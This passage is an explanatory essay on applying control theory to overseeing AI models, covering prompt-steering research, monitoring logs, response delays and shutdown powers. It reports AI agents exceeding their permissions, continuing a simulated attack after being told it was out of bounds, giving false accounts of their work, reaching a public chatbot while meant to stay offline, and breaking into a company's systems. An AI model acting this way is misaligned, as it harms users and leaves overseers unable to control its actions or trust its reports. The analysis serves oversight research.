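A model with two weights, scored by their sum, shows the difference between controllability and observability. The model is controllable because training can adjust each weight separately. But it isn't observable from the score, since weights of 1 and 2 give a score of 3, and so do weights of −9 and 12. Any known adjustment changes both sums by the same amount, so someone who sees only the scores can never tell the two cases apart. They can hold the score near 3 while random noise moves the individual weights further and further from their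 starting values. Similarly, a developer who trains a model to keep one safety score steady can miss a change in something the score doesn't measure.

Unlike in this example, OpenAI can read every weight exactly and doesn't need to estimate them, but it doesn't know c, which Perrier assumes is known. Nobody has a formula for calculating from a large model's weights how often it will exceed its permissions, and the real relationship is nothing like a simple sum.

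Perrier expects the objection that modern AI systems are too large and irregular for this kind of mathematics. He replies that control theory has methods for uncertain systems and that approximate models can still give useful bounds. He may be right, but his example doesn't show it, because it is entirely linear and the effect of the weights is given. The theory is more useful here for asking what a developer can measure and change.

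The trade-off between persistence and scope is an example. Suppose OpenAI could adjust only how strongly training rewards a model for finishing its task. That setting would determine both how persistent the model is and how often it oversteps, and there might be no value at which both were acceptable. A second input, such as software outside the model that blocks any command the user hasn't authorised, could let OpenAI train for persistence without relying entirely on the model's restraint. But the software has to recognise what the user has authorised, which is easy when the user has listed the permitted folders but hard when the request is vague.

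### How far prompts control a model

Users control a language model mostly through what they write to it. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) measured how well this works in *What's the Magic Word?*. They took passages from Wikipedia and searched for a few tokens to put in front of each one that would make a model continue it with a chosen token. Using three models of 7 to 40 billion weights with greedy decoding, and adding at most ten tokens, they could get the actual next word in at least 97% of cases and any of the 75 most likely tokens in at least 85%. Sometimes four tokens or fewer were enough to turn one of the least likely continuations into the most likely.

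That makes the models look very controllable, but finding these prompts took an optimisation program, which an attacker can use too. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) calls a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text makes the model almost certain to produce it. A developer doesn't want this kind of controllability, because the meaningful sentences include dangerous instructions. The developer wants people to be able to steer the model anywhere within a safe range but not outside it.

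Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, examined something closer to ordinary use. They asked three small models to write a story with a given level of formality, from 0 to 1, and scored the result with another program. If the score didn't match the request, they told the model in the next message which level they had wanted and which it had produced. They counted a level as controllable if the requests could produce it from at least 90% of the opening messages they tried.

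Without examples in the request, none of the models could reach every level within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. The models often overshot the requested level, even though each feedback message gave them both that level and the one they had reached.

A model that can produce every level, given the right request, may still miss the level a user asks for. In a series of Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, the larger ones could reach more of the range. But even the largest missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1 where two numbers picked at random differ by 0.33 on average. Accuracy depended heavily on the task. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect when asked for an even or odd number, or for a text of a certain length.

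Cheng and colleagues also calculated how many prompts a tester has to sample. To find every one of N possible results that at least a fraction p of the prompts would produce, with confidence 1 − δ, the tester needs at least N samples and also at least

m = ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

For ten levels of formality, p = 1% and 95% confidence, that is 528 samples. With a single result, m is about 3/p, which is the rule of three again. The formula has the same weakness when the developer wants to prevent the result. Random sampling may never find a one-in-a-billion prompt, but Bhargava and colleagues' method searches for such prompts.

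All these models are much smaller than GPT-6.1 Astra, and larger ones seem easier to steer, so the figures probably understate how well a current model follows a request about style. The figures also concern short pieces of text, whereas the user of an agent wants control over hundreds of actions. An instruction gives no control if the agent mentions it and then disregards it. The AI Security Institute found that in some runs GPT-6 Astra continued its simulated attack after being told explicitly that anything not listed was out of bounds, and that it sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the scope before taking it.

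### Steering an agent at work

An agent working for a customer meets some of the four requirements for feedback control (measurement, a short-range model, speed and strong inputs) better than others.

A developer can measure part of what an agent does by using software outside the model to record every command the agent runs and every file it changes, so nobody has to rely on the agent's own summary. GPT-6.1 Astra's false accounts of its work are therefore more dangerous to a customer who reads only the summary than to an engineer who reads the log. But a log doesn't show what happens on other people's computers after the agent contacts them, and a long one may take hours to check.

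The short-range model is less dependable. Developers can usually predict that an agent will stop if its program ends, but they can't be as sure what it will do if they refuse a request or remind it of the rules, as the runs with GPT-6 Astra showed.

An incident on 20 September shows how a slow response can weaken control over an agent. An agent that OpenAI was training, which was not GPT-6.1 Astra, reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to work offline. According to Mint, the monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 90 actions in 15 minutes and 900 in two and a half hours. A developer can avoid this delay by making the agent wait for approval before any risky step, but then a person has to be available to approve it, and the agent loses some of the independence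 that makes it useful.

Developers do have strong inputs. They can cut off an agent's access to tools, end its run or withdraw the model. OpenAI paused a large training run in the summer of 2026 and restarted it on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. These inputs work whether or not anyone understands why the model misbehaved, but they can't undo what an agent has already done. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated one of the models involved in the July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face only after OpenAI's agents had broken into the company's systems.

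Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra avoided that problem, because OpenAI acted before any customer had given the model a task. The company needed evidence that the model would exceed users' instructions too often, and the power to withhold it, but didn't need to predict which user's instructions it would exceed, or when. OpenAI also gave up the work a more persistent model would have done for its customers, and still has to find out how to train one that stops when it should.
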